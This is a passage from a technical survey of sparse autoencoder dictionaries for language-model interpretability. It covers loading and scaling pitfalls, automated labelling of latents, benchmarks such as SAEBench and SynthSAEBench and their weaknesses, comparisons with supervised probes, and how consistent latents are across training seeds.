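Qwen3.5 27B shows how easily two groups could end up with different latents:

- SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* page lists the name `layer0` twice, in one release with an L0 of 50 and another with an L0 of 100. Both have 81,920 latents.
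- Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page uses the name `31-qwenscope-res-80k`, which leaves out L0.
- SAELens numbers the layers from 0 to 63, but *Qwen-Scope* numbers them from 1 to 64, so "layer 31" could be either of two layers.
- This is the only model in the collection whose dictionaries come from the instruction-tuned version.

*Qwen-Scope* reports stopping a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer by suppressing latent 6159, which is active on Chinese text. Neither the caption nor the accompanying text gives the layer, and all 544 dictionaries have a latent 6159, so the number doesn't identify which one was suppressed.

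SAELens names follow no single pattern. In one set of GPT-2 dictionaries, each name is a hook point, such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, but Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page says that names aren't always hook points. `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering layer 8, which is the same as the stream leaving layer 7, so a reader who sees only "layer 8" could easily choose the wrong hook point.

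### The right shape but the wrong activations

After finding the right dictionary, a researcher still has to give it the right activations, and the software does little to check them. SAELens' quick-start code passes an array of random numbers to a Gemma Scope dictionary, which encodes them without an error because the array has the required 2,304 dimensions.

Weight processing is one source of error, because a dictionary trained on processed activations can have latents that are active in the wrong places when someone uses it on raw ones. As an earlier section explained, centring a model's weights turns a residual stream of (1, 7) into (−3, 3) without changing the model's predictions. A latent that reads the second coordinate and has a threshold of 5 is off for the processed activation but has a value of 7 for the raw one.

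Scaling causes similar errors. If the training code multiplied activations by a constant $s$ and subtracted the decoder bias before encoding, the encoder computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(s x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Dividing both sides by $s$ gives

$$\frac{z}{s} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + \frac{b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}} b_{\text{dec}}}{s}$$

The publisher can store the last term as a new encoder bias and divide the thresholds and the decoder bias by $s$ too. The dictionary then accepts raw activations and selects the same latents as before. Both Gemma Scope collections come in this form, and Llama Scope's weights also include the scaling. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* instead stores the constant in each file, and the user has to apply it.

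Forgetting the constant can turn on a latent that should be off, as the section on sparse autoencoders showed. Applying it to a dictionary whose weights already include it can have the opposite effect. Suppose $s$ is 0.01, the biases are zero, and a latent had a threshold of 0.5 on the scaled activations. In the published weights the threshold is 50, so a raw pre-activation of 80 should turn the latent on. Scaling the input again shrinks the pre-activation to 0.8, and the latent stays off.

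In a TopK dictionary, forgetting to scale is harder to notice because the number of active latents never changes. For example, suppose two latents read the first and second coordinates, with biases of 0 and 1, and $k = 1$ and $s = 0.1$. The raw activation (30, 25) should be scaled to (3, 2.5), which gives pre-activations of 3 and 3.5, so TopK selects the second latent. Without scaling, the pre-activations are 30 and 26, so TopK selects the first.

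A configuration file can prevent these errors if it records:

- the exact model version and the hook point (`hook_name` in SAELens' tables);
- the weight-processing options used when loading the model;
- the scaling constant, and whether the weights already include it;
- whether to subtract the decoder bias before encoding;
- which tokens the training left out.

A dictionary doesn't learn to represent tokens that are excluded from its training. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens at the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* excludes activations with extremely large norms, which in two of its models occur mostly at the first token.

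The user can detect a mismatch by measuring L0 and reconstruction error on ordinary text and comparing them with the published values, using the same formulas and excluding the same tokens. Small differences are normal. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on texts of 1,024 tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. An L0 of 2 or 2,000 would point to a loading error. The dictionaries also worked on the instruction-tuned version of Llama, except at the last layer.

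A more direct check is to run the same prompt locally and on Neuronpedia, which accepts new prompts for many models, and compare a single latent's values. If the values all differ by roughly the same factor, the likely cause is scaling, and if they seem unrelated, the layer or dictionary is probably wrong. This doesn't work for Qwen3.5 27B, because Neuronpedia can't run that model on new text.

### How a latent gets its label

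A dictionary contains only numbers, so somebody has to work out what each latent responds to. In March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 60 million latents and other learned concepts, with over 50 million descriptions, according to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. A person who checked one description a minute without a break would need about 95 years. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions and often to test them too, which is called automated interpretation. A typical procedure has four steps:

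1. Run a large sample of text through the model and dictionary, and record where the latent is active and how strongly.
2. Show some of the activating texts to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, the judge, with new texts in random order. The latent is active on some of these and inactive on others, and the judge has to say which is which.
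4. Compare the judge's answers with the latent's real activations.

Such a test is called *detection* in Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for this work. Delphi also offers *fuzzing*, in which the judge is given texts with certain words highlighted and predicts whether the latent is active on those words. This tests whether a description identifies the right words, not just the right texts. McDougall and colleagues scored the Gemma Scope 2 latents with a test like detection, but they also showed the explainer some texts on which the latent was inactive.

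Llama Scope used a simpler method. GPT-4o read the 20 texts that activated a latent most strongly, wrote a description, and rated how consistent the pattern was, from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). This rating doesn't test whether the description predicts anything about new texts. The researchers manually checked some of the 768 latents they sampled and found no discernible pattern in about 10% of those.

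Labels can change while the latents stay the same. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels for many Gemma Scope latents, written with a new prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who quotes a label from the site should record the date and the explainer, or save the exported data.

### What the score depends on

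Suppose a latent is active only on French recipes, and the explainer labels it "French text". The judge gets ten texts that activate the latent and ten random texts that don't. If the random texts are nearly all in English, the judge will classify all 20 correctly. If ten passages from French novels replace the random texts, the judge will classify all 20 as activating the latent, and the score for the same latent and label will fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

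In *Gemma Scope 2*, latents that were active more often got slightly lower scores. This may be partly because the judge finds it harder to tell random text apart from the texts that activate a latent when those texts are of many kinds than when they are all about one rare disease, even if the descriptions are equally good.

A label's score also depends on which activating texts are used to write and test it. Suppose a latent responds to lists of quantities in any language, but most strongly to those in French recipes, which make up a tenth of the texts that activate it. An explainer that sees only the top 20 examples will write "French recipes". The label can score 100% if the judge is also tested on top examples, but if the test draws from all the activating texts, the judge will recognise only a tenth of them. If the negative examples are easy enough for the judge to reject them all, the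 score is then (10% + 100%) / 2 = 55%.

He and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their results. They found no significant difference in consistency between TopK dictionaries and standard ones. But TopK is meant to remove weak, less relevant activations, and they examined only the strongest ones, so they couldn't have measured that benefit.

A label can score highly on a balanced test and still perform poorly on ordinary text. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of activating texts and correctly rejects 95% of the others, for a score of 95%. If the latent is active on one text in 1,000, then 100,000 texts include 100 that activate it. The judge will find 95 of these but will also wrongly select 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers will be right. Someone who finds a latent by searching Neuronpedia for "French recipes" and assumes it is active on all French recipes could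 make many such errors.

The score also depends on the explainer and the judge. Neuronpedia began as a reference site for GPT-2 Small's neurons, with a game in which people described them. Lin reports that half of the more than 10,000 descriptions players submitted scored higher than GPT-4's. So a low score for an automatic label doesn't mean no good description exists. A weak judge can also give a good description a low score, for example if it fails to interpret a technical term, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

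A high score also doesn't show that the model learned the concept during training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores don't distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights.

### Do ready-made dictionaries narrow the field?

Before most of these collections existed, researchers already worried about which models the field studied. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open model in each of 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability research. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where random guessing scores 25%. Much stronger open models were available by then, and the researchers suggest that engineering difficulties kept people from using them.

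That figure measures how capable the models were, not how many different ones researchers used. It is also too old to show what effect published dictionaries have had since. A count of the models and dictionaries that appear in papers from 2025 and 2026 would be more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

Research is likely to concentrate somewhat on a few sets of dictionaries. Anyone who wants dictionaries for every layer of a fairly capable model will find it easiest to choose Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses Llama Scope and both Gemma Scope collections. Defaults may narrow the choice further. SAELens' example code loads a 16,384-latent dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so many newcomers will try that one first.

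Sharing a few models makes it easier for researchers to check one another's work, but it can also make a finding look more general than it is. In Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2, each layer tends to partly oppose the previous one, so researchers who generalized from only one of these families would have been wrong about at least one of the others. Papers that use the same dictionary also share its faults, so a latent missing from the dictionary will be missing from all of them.

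Published dictionaries have probably moved some research to larger models. Without them, a group that can't afford to train dictionaries for a 27-billion-parameter model might have stayed with GPT-2 Small. The choice of dictionaries is still limited for larger models. Neuronpedia's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers a single layer, so researchers can't use it for the layer-by-layer studies that are possible with the smaller models.

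## Measuring the quality of a dictionary

People who publish a dictionary usually report how sparse it is and how well it reconstructs activations. Neither number measures whether the latents match anything in the model, because nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare them with. Researchers have tried to get around this by testing what the latents can be used for, by building artificial data with known features, and by comparing dictionaries with random ones and with simpler methods.

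### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A low L0 makes each token's reconstruction easier to interpret, but a dictionary can have a low L0 and perfect reconstruction without being useful. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it wouldn't explain anything about how the model represents information.

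*Explained variance* measures reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The result is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) both use this formula, which adds up the errors over all tokens before dividing. Computing the fraction for each token and then averaging can give a different result. Suppose two tokens have squared distances from $\bar{x}$ of 2 and 100, and the SAE makes a squared error of 1 on each. The formula gives 1 − 2/102, or 0.98. The separate fractions are 0.5 and 0.99, which average 0.745.

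The ratio of sums is also sensitive to the very long activation that many texts have at their first token. In the earlier example of 256 tokens, the first activation has length 3,000 and the rest have length 100. If the average activation is near zero, and the SAE reconstructs the first token perfectly but leaves 30% of the variance unexplained on the rest, explained variance is 0.93 with the first token and 0.70 without it. The "explained variance" in a training log could be any of these numbers, so a paper should give the formula and specify which tokens it excludes.

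*Loss recovered* measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss after an ablation. SAEBench, the benchmark suite described below, sets the activation to zero for $H_0$. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3, and the loss with zero ablation is 12. Loss recovered is then 8.7/9, or 0.967. If $H_0$ is instead measured by replacing the activation with its mean, and that loss is 6, the same reconstruction scores 2.7/3, or 0.90.

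Zero ablation often damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In this example, an SAE that raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 would still score 0.89. Even the rise to 3.3 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 26%. Reporting the three losses along with the score would let readers see how much the SAE raises the loss.

### SAEBench's eight metrics

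*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. SAEBench has eight metrics, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser for the results.

| Metric | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure the loss |
| Automated interpretability | have a language model describe a latent, then predict which texts activate it |
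| Sparse probing | train a classifier for a known concept on only 1, 2 or 5 latents |
| Feature absorption | check whether other latents take over part of a general latent's job |
| RAVEL | change one fact about an entity by editing latents, and check that other facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | suppress latents for hazardous biology, and check that unrelated knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | remove a misleading cue from a biased classifier by ablating latents |
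| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | ablate one class's latents, and check that only that class's classifier gets worse |

For RAVEL, the software copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The aim might be to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the copying makes the intended change and how well it avoids other changes.

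SCR starts with a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The software ablates the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on profession alone. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.35, or 0.43.

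TPP does not require a misleading cue. If ablating the "accountant" latents lowers the accuracy of the accountant classifier by 0.30 and that of the classifiers for other professions by 0.02 on average, the TPP score is 0.28. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper gives −0.28, but SAEBench treats high scores as good, so the published scores presumably have the opposite sign from the formula.

The term "automated interpretability" is also used for different quantities. In SAEBench, the judge sees 14 texts per latent, 10 chosen at random and 4 chosen because they activate it. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. On a test with 10 active and 10 inactive texts, like one described later in this section, the same judge would be right 50% of the time, so a score of 85% is a much better result on that test than in SAEBench.

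### Feature absorption

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model represents "mammal" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for pigs, so its activation is (1, 0) on "cow" and (1, 1) on "pig". A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) matches the model's features and uses two latents on "pig". A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs both words equally well and uses only one latent on each. If a tenth of mammal words are "pig", L0 on mammal words is 1.1 with the first dictionary and 1.0 with the second, so training for sparsity favours the second.

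In that dictionary, the first latent is active on every mammal except pigs. Someone who used it to find text about mammals would miss text about pigs, and ablating it to remove the idea of a mammal would leave that idea intact on "pig". In real dictionaries the gaps can look arbitrary. A latent for words that start with S might miss 5% of them, and a reader couldn't tell from its top examples.

SAEBench measures absorption on first letters because the right answers are easy to obtain. The software trains an ordinary classifier for each letter on the model's activations and takes the classifier's direction as the true feature. It then finds the main latents for that letter. When they account for too little of the feature on a token, the absorption score is

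$$\frac{\text{other latents' contribution}}{\text{other latents' contribution} + \text{main latents' contribution}}$$

If we treat "mammal" the same way, the score on "pig" is 1, because the first latent contributes nothing. If the first latent were weakly active and contributed 0.4, and other latents contributed 0.6, the score would be 0.6. The final result is the average score over all the words that the classifier gets right.

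When Chanin and others described absorption in 2024, they also required that ablating the absorbing latents affect the model's spelling. SAEBench's developers dropped this requirement so that the test would work in later layers, where the model has already moved the information to another token. Their version therefore measures how latents align with a classifier, not how they affect the model. With the default settings, any active latent that points even slightly in the classifier's direction can count as absorbing, so accidental overlap may raise the score.

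### What SAEBench found

SAEBench trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) and Pythia-160M (layer 8), using the same 500 million tokens in the same order for each. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the target L0 ranged from 20 to 640.

The main result is that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse than several other architectures but separate concepts better. With the largest dictionaries on Gemma and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK gave the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (a variant that changes its sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU. Yet at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka came first on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), an advantage that a comparison of reconstruction alone would have missed. The developers report that hierarchical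 SAEs lead by 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

Larger dictionaries make the conflict sharper:

| Change from 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Most kinds of SAE | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | better | better |
| Absorption | worse | slightly worse |
| SCR | worse | better |

The developers suggest that larger dictionaries split general concepts into many narrow latents, and that the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE prevent this. SCR still fell with dictionary size when they varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, which suggests the decline isn't only due to the default of 20 being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries may also have done worse because they needed more training tokens and every dictionary got the same number. Gemma Scope makes this less likely, because its wider dictionaries also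 did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP despite generally having more training tokens.

Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above an L0 of 200. Their advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M, which the developers attribute to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions poorly. No single L0 was best on every metric. The developers recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, although TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above 400. A comparison of two architectures should include several dictionaries of each kind, trained over a range of L0, because a difference at one setting may come from sparsity alone.

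### Scoring SAEs against known features

In artificial data, the researcher chooses the features and can check whether an SAE finds them. SynthSAEBench does this on a larger scale than earlier toy examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 random directions. For each activation they draw which features are present, give each a strength $c_i$, and add up the results:

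$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

Some features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. About two thirds of the features belong to trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be present at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". The features also have weak random correlations. On average, 34 features are present at once.

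The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than there are features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true feature directions, with each latent paired with a different direction. F1 measures how well a latent detects its closest feature. For example, a latent that is active on 80 of a feature's 100 occurrences and on 20 other inputs has an F1 of 0.8.

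Matryoshka SAEs again reconstructed poorly but had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both scores. Explained variance can even rise as the dictionary gets worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the data fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

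Ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations reached a mean F1 of 0.974. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because each used a threshold chosen to maximise F1 on labelled data, whereas a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. The result still shows that the activations contain enough information to detect the features far more accurately than the latents do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports much worse recovery on a different artificial dataset. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others,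 all four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The two datasets differ in difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso approximate the overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. This gives 0.28 for the data in *Sanity Checks* and 0.11 for SynthSAEBench, so by this measure the features in *Sanity Checks* overlap about two and a half times as much, which makes them harder to tell apart. The scores also treat missing features differently. MCC averages over the 4,096 matched pairs, so the 12,288 features without a latent don't lower it, whereas every feature the SAE misses lowers the recovery rate in *Sanity Checks*.

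It is hard to say how closely either dataset resembles a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the amount of overlap in SynthSAEBench to roughly what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows how many features Gemma has. They also note that SynthSAEBench simplifies by making every feature a single straight direction and by not placing related features near each other, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include.

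They defend their data by pointing out that it reproduces several patterns known from real models, including the strengths and weaknesses of Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since they knew the patterns when they designed the benchmark. They also argue that an SAE that fails on such idealised data has little chance of working on a real model. That doesn't quite follow, because the artificial data may be harder in some ways. They estimate that its features overlap more than trillions of features would in a large modern model.

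Training one SAE on the benchmark takes only 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, and SAELens includes a tutorial. Lin and colleagues report that Chanin has also had Claude work unsupervised to try to improve SAEs' scores on the benchmark. An architecture tuned this way would need testing on a real model, since it could score well only because of a simplification in the benchmark's data.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tries to get known features from a model that processes real text. The researchers trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. These neurons scored 0.866 on automated interpretability (the test with a 50% floor), compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers then treated the neurons' output vectors as the true features and trained two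 dictionaries, a transcoder and an SAE, on one layer. The transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, and the SAE's had 0.465.

This supports using transcoders to study MLPs, but the test was unusually favorable to them. The transcoder had the same number of units as the MLP, the same number active and nearly the same formula, so it could in principle copy the MLP exactly. A transcoder trained on an ordinary MLP has no such simple solution to learn.

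### Testing the benchmark itself

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, checked six of its evaluations. One is sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. To test sparse probing, SCR and TPP, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data and built equivalents of the SAEBench tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is present. If a metric works, SAEs that recover more features should score higher on it. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real language model.

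Sparse probing passed, with rank correlations with MCC of 0.49 to 0.76 when the target was a single common feature. But nearly all of the SAEs scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't rank good SAEs. SCR and TPP did much worse. Their correlation with MCC depended on how many latents the software ablated:

| Latents ablated | 10 | 100 | 500 |
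| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features common enough for the SAE to learn | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for it to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last row should be near zero, because a dictionary can't separate features it doesn't contain. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, also scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

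Chanin found problems on Gemma 2 2B too. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. Some scores also changed when he repeated the evaluation on the same dictionary. TPP with 50 latents averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Sae-probes with five latents averaged 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 was enough.

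This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they won. SAEBench's main results come from ablating 20 latents, and Chanin found that SCR was already negatively correlated with MCC at 50. Sparse probing, RAVEL and the SynthSAEBench scores still support the original result. Chanin didn't audit absorption.

SAEBench can detect a large change of architecture, but someone who uses it to choose between two similar settings will often be choosing at random. When Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, only 7 of 34 measurements varied between them by more than noise, and four of those measured reconstruction.

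In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) also tried to reduce noise, by avoiding the language-model judge. They wrote 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about one subject, and measured how much the most responsive latent differs between the two stories. Their score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability scores, but only after they subtracted a penalty based on sparsity and adjusted its weight to maximise the agreement. Without the penalty the correlation was 0.55, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the stories contribute.

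### Random models and random dictionaries

A metric for what a model has learned should give a low score when the model has learned nothing. Heap and others tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these SAEs from SAEs on trained models. One likely reason is that a random transformer's activations still carry information about the current word. A latent that is active on "recipe" is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about recipes.

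SAEBench ran a similar control with more metrics. It trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of two versions of Pythia-1B, one untrained and one trained. It couldn't use loss recovered, because the untrained model predicts so badly that ablation barely changes its loss, so $H_{\text{orig}} - H_0$ is close to zero. Instead, it compared the model's whole output distribution with and without the reconstruction.

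The SAEs on the trained model scored much higher than those on the random model on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly higher on automated interpretability, and lower on TPP. The developers caution against reading much into the TPP result, since TPP measures changes in classifiers that were already less accurate on the random model. They also note that Heap and others used a different interpretability test, based on individual words instead of whole texts. The developers' results partly answer the criticism, because sparse probing can distinguish a trained model from a random one, even though automated interpretability reveals little about whether a model has learned a concept.

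*Sanity Checks* keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov and colleagues used three versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions are random and never change.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

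They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. Their headline comparison is:

| Metric | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The sparse probing gap between ordinary SAEs and the random baseline looks small, but the range of scores is also small. SAEBench reports 0.65 at the same layer for probing single coordinates of the residual stream. If the two papers' scores are comparable, ordinary SAEs improve on raw coordinates by 0.07, and the random baseline achieves more than half of that improvement. On RAVEL, training the whole SAE made no difference.

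However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, which leaves it plenty of room to learn a feature. The fully frozen versions also train half of the SAE. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, so an SAE with random decoder directions and a trained encoder could legitimately score well on both.

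These points limit what the control can show about SAEs, but if a dictionary with random directions scores nearly the same as a trained one, the score is still poor evidence that the trained directions mean anything. Korznikov and colleagues claim only that current metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and propose that future papers report the frozen baselines alongside their own results.

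### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE can be useful even if its latents aren't the model's true features, as long as it does some job better than the alternatives. Chanin cites three studies from 2025 in which SAEs did worse.

Kantamneni and others compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with logistic regression on the original activations. The SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression with little data, with wrong labels, and when the test data differed from the training data. Logistic regression should do better when there are plenty of good labels, because it can use every coordinate, but an SAE could have helped when labels were scarce by narrowing the search to a few promising directions. The sae-probes metric grew out of this work.

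Wu and others introduced AxBench, in which SAEs did worse at steering a model than prompting did. They also did worse than a *difference in means*, which requires no dictionary. This is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. If these averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector is (3, 0).

Researchers at Google DeepMind reported similar failures on a safety-related detection task and announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

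Supervised methods also do better at editing facts. On RAVEL, SAEBench's developers got 0.87 with a method that learns directions for each attribute from labelled examples, while Chanin measured 0.706 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and others published in 2025, similarly tests whether a method can locate a variable that the model uses in a task. Again, a supervised method did best, and SAE latents were no better than the model's own neurons.

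Some of the steering gap may come from choosing the wrong latents rather than from the dictionary itself. People often pick a latent because it is active on text about a concept, but a latent that detects the concept in the input may not make the model write about it. Arad and others argued in 2025 that latents rarely do both well. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with supervised methods.

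Peng and others gave a more general reply the same year, arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Logistic regression and difference in means need labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas an SAE can be trained without labels. A researcher who wants to know why a model treats two sets of documents differently can look for latents that are active on one set and not the other, and may find a difference that nobody would have labelled.

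Current benchmarks hardly measure how well a dictionary helps researchers find concepts they didn't expect. Sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP all test concepts chosen in advance, which cover a small fraction of a dictionary's latents. Automated interpretability can score any latent, including unexpected ones, but its scores barely differ between trained models and models with random weights. A better test might be to hide an unusual property in a model or a set of documents and count how often researchers find it with and without an SAE.

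## Whether results repeat across seeds, settings and software

Two researchers can train SAEs on the same model and text and get different latents, because training starts from random weights. Different dictionary sizes can also produce different latents, and different ablation methods can give the same circuit different scores. Shared software removes some of this variation and makes some of it easier to measure, but can also hide it.

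### Matching the latents of two runs

Since latent numbers don't carry over from one dictionary to another, researchers compare runs by looking for pairs of latents with similar directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose run A and run B have two latents each, with these similarities:

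| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their similarities total 1.20, compared with 0.95 for the other pairing. This gives A2 a partner with a similarity of only 0.30. If we instead match each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B, both match B1. With a threshold of 0.7, half of A's latents reappear in B under one-to-one matching, and all of them do under nearest-neighbour matching.

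The two methods rarely disagree this much on real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

Paulo and Belrose also compare encoder vectors. They match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and call a latent *shared* only if both matchings give it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call the rest orphans.

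### How many latents survive a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30%.

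Some orphans are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test where guessing gives 0.5. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated description. On average, latents that reappeared in more runs had better descriptions, but training a single SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

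Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They propose to measure consistency with a pairwise version of the mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which compares two learned dictionaries instead of one dictionary with the true features. For two dictionaries of $m$ latents with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$ of length 1,

$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} \rvert$$

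where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8, using 500 million tokens and three runs per setting. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80.

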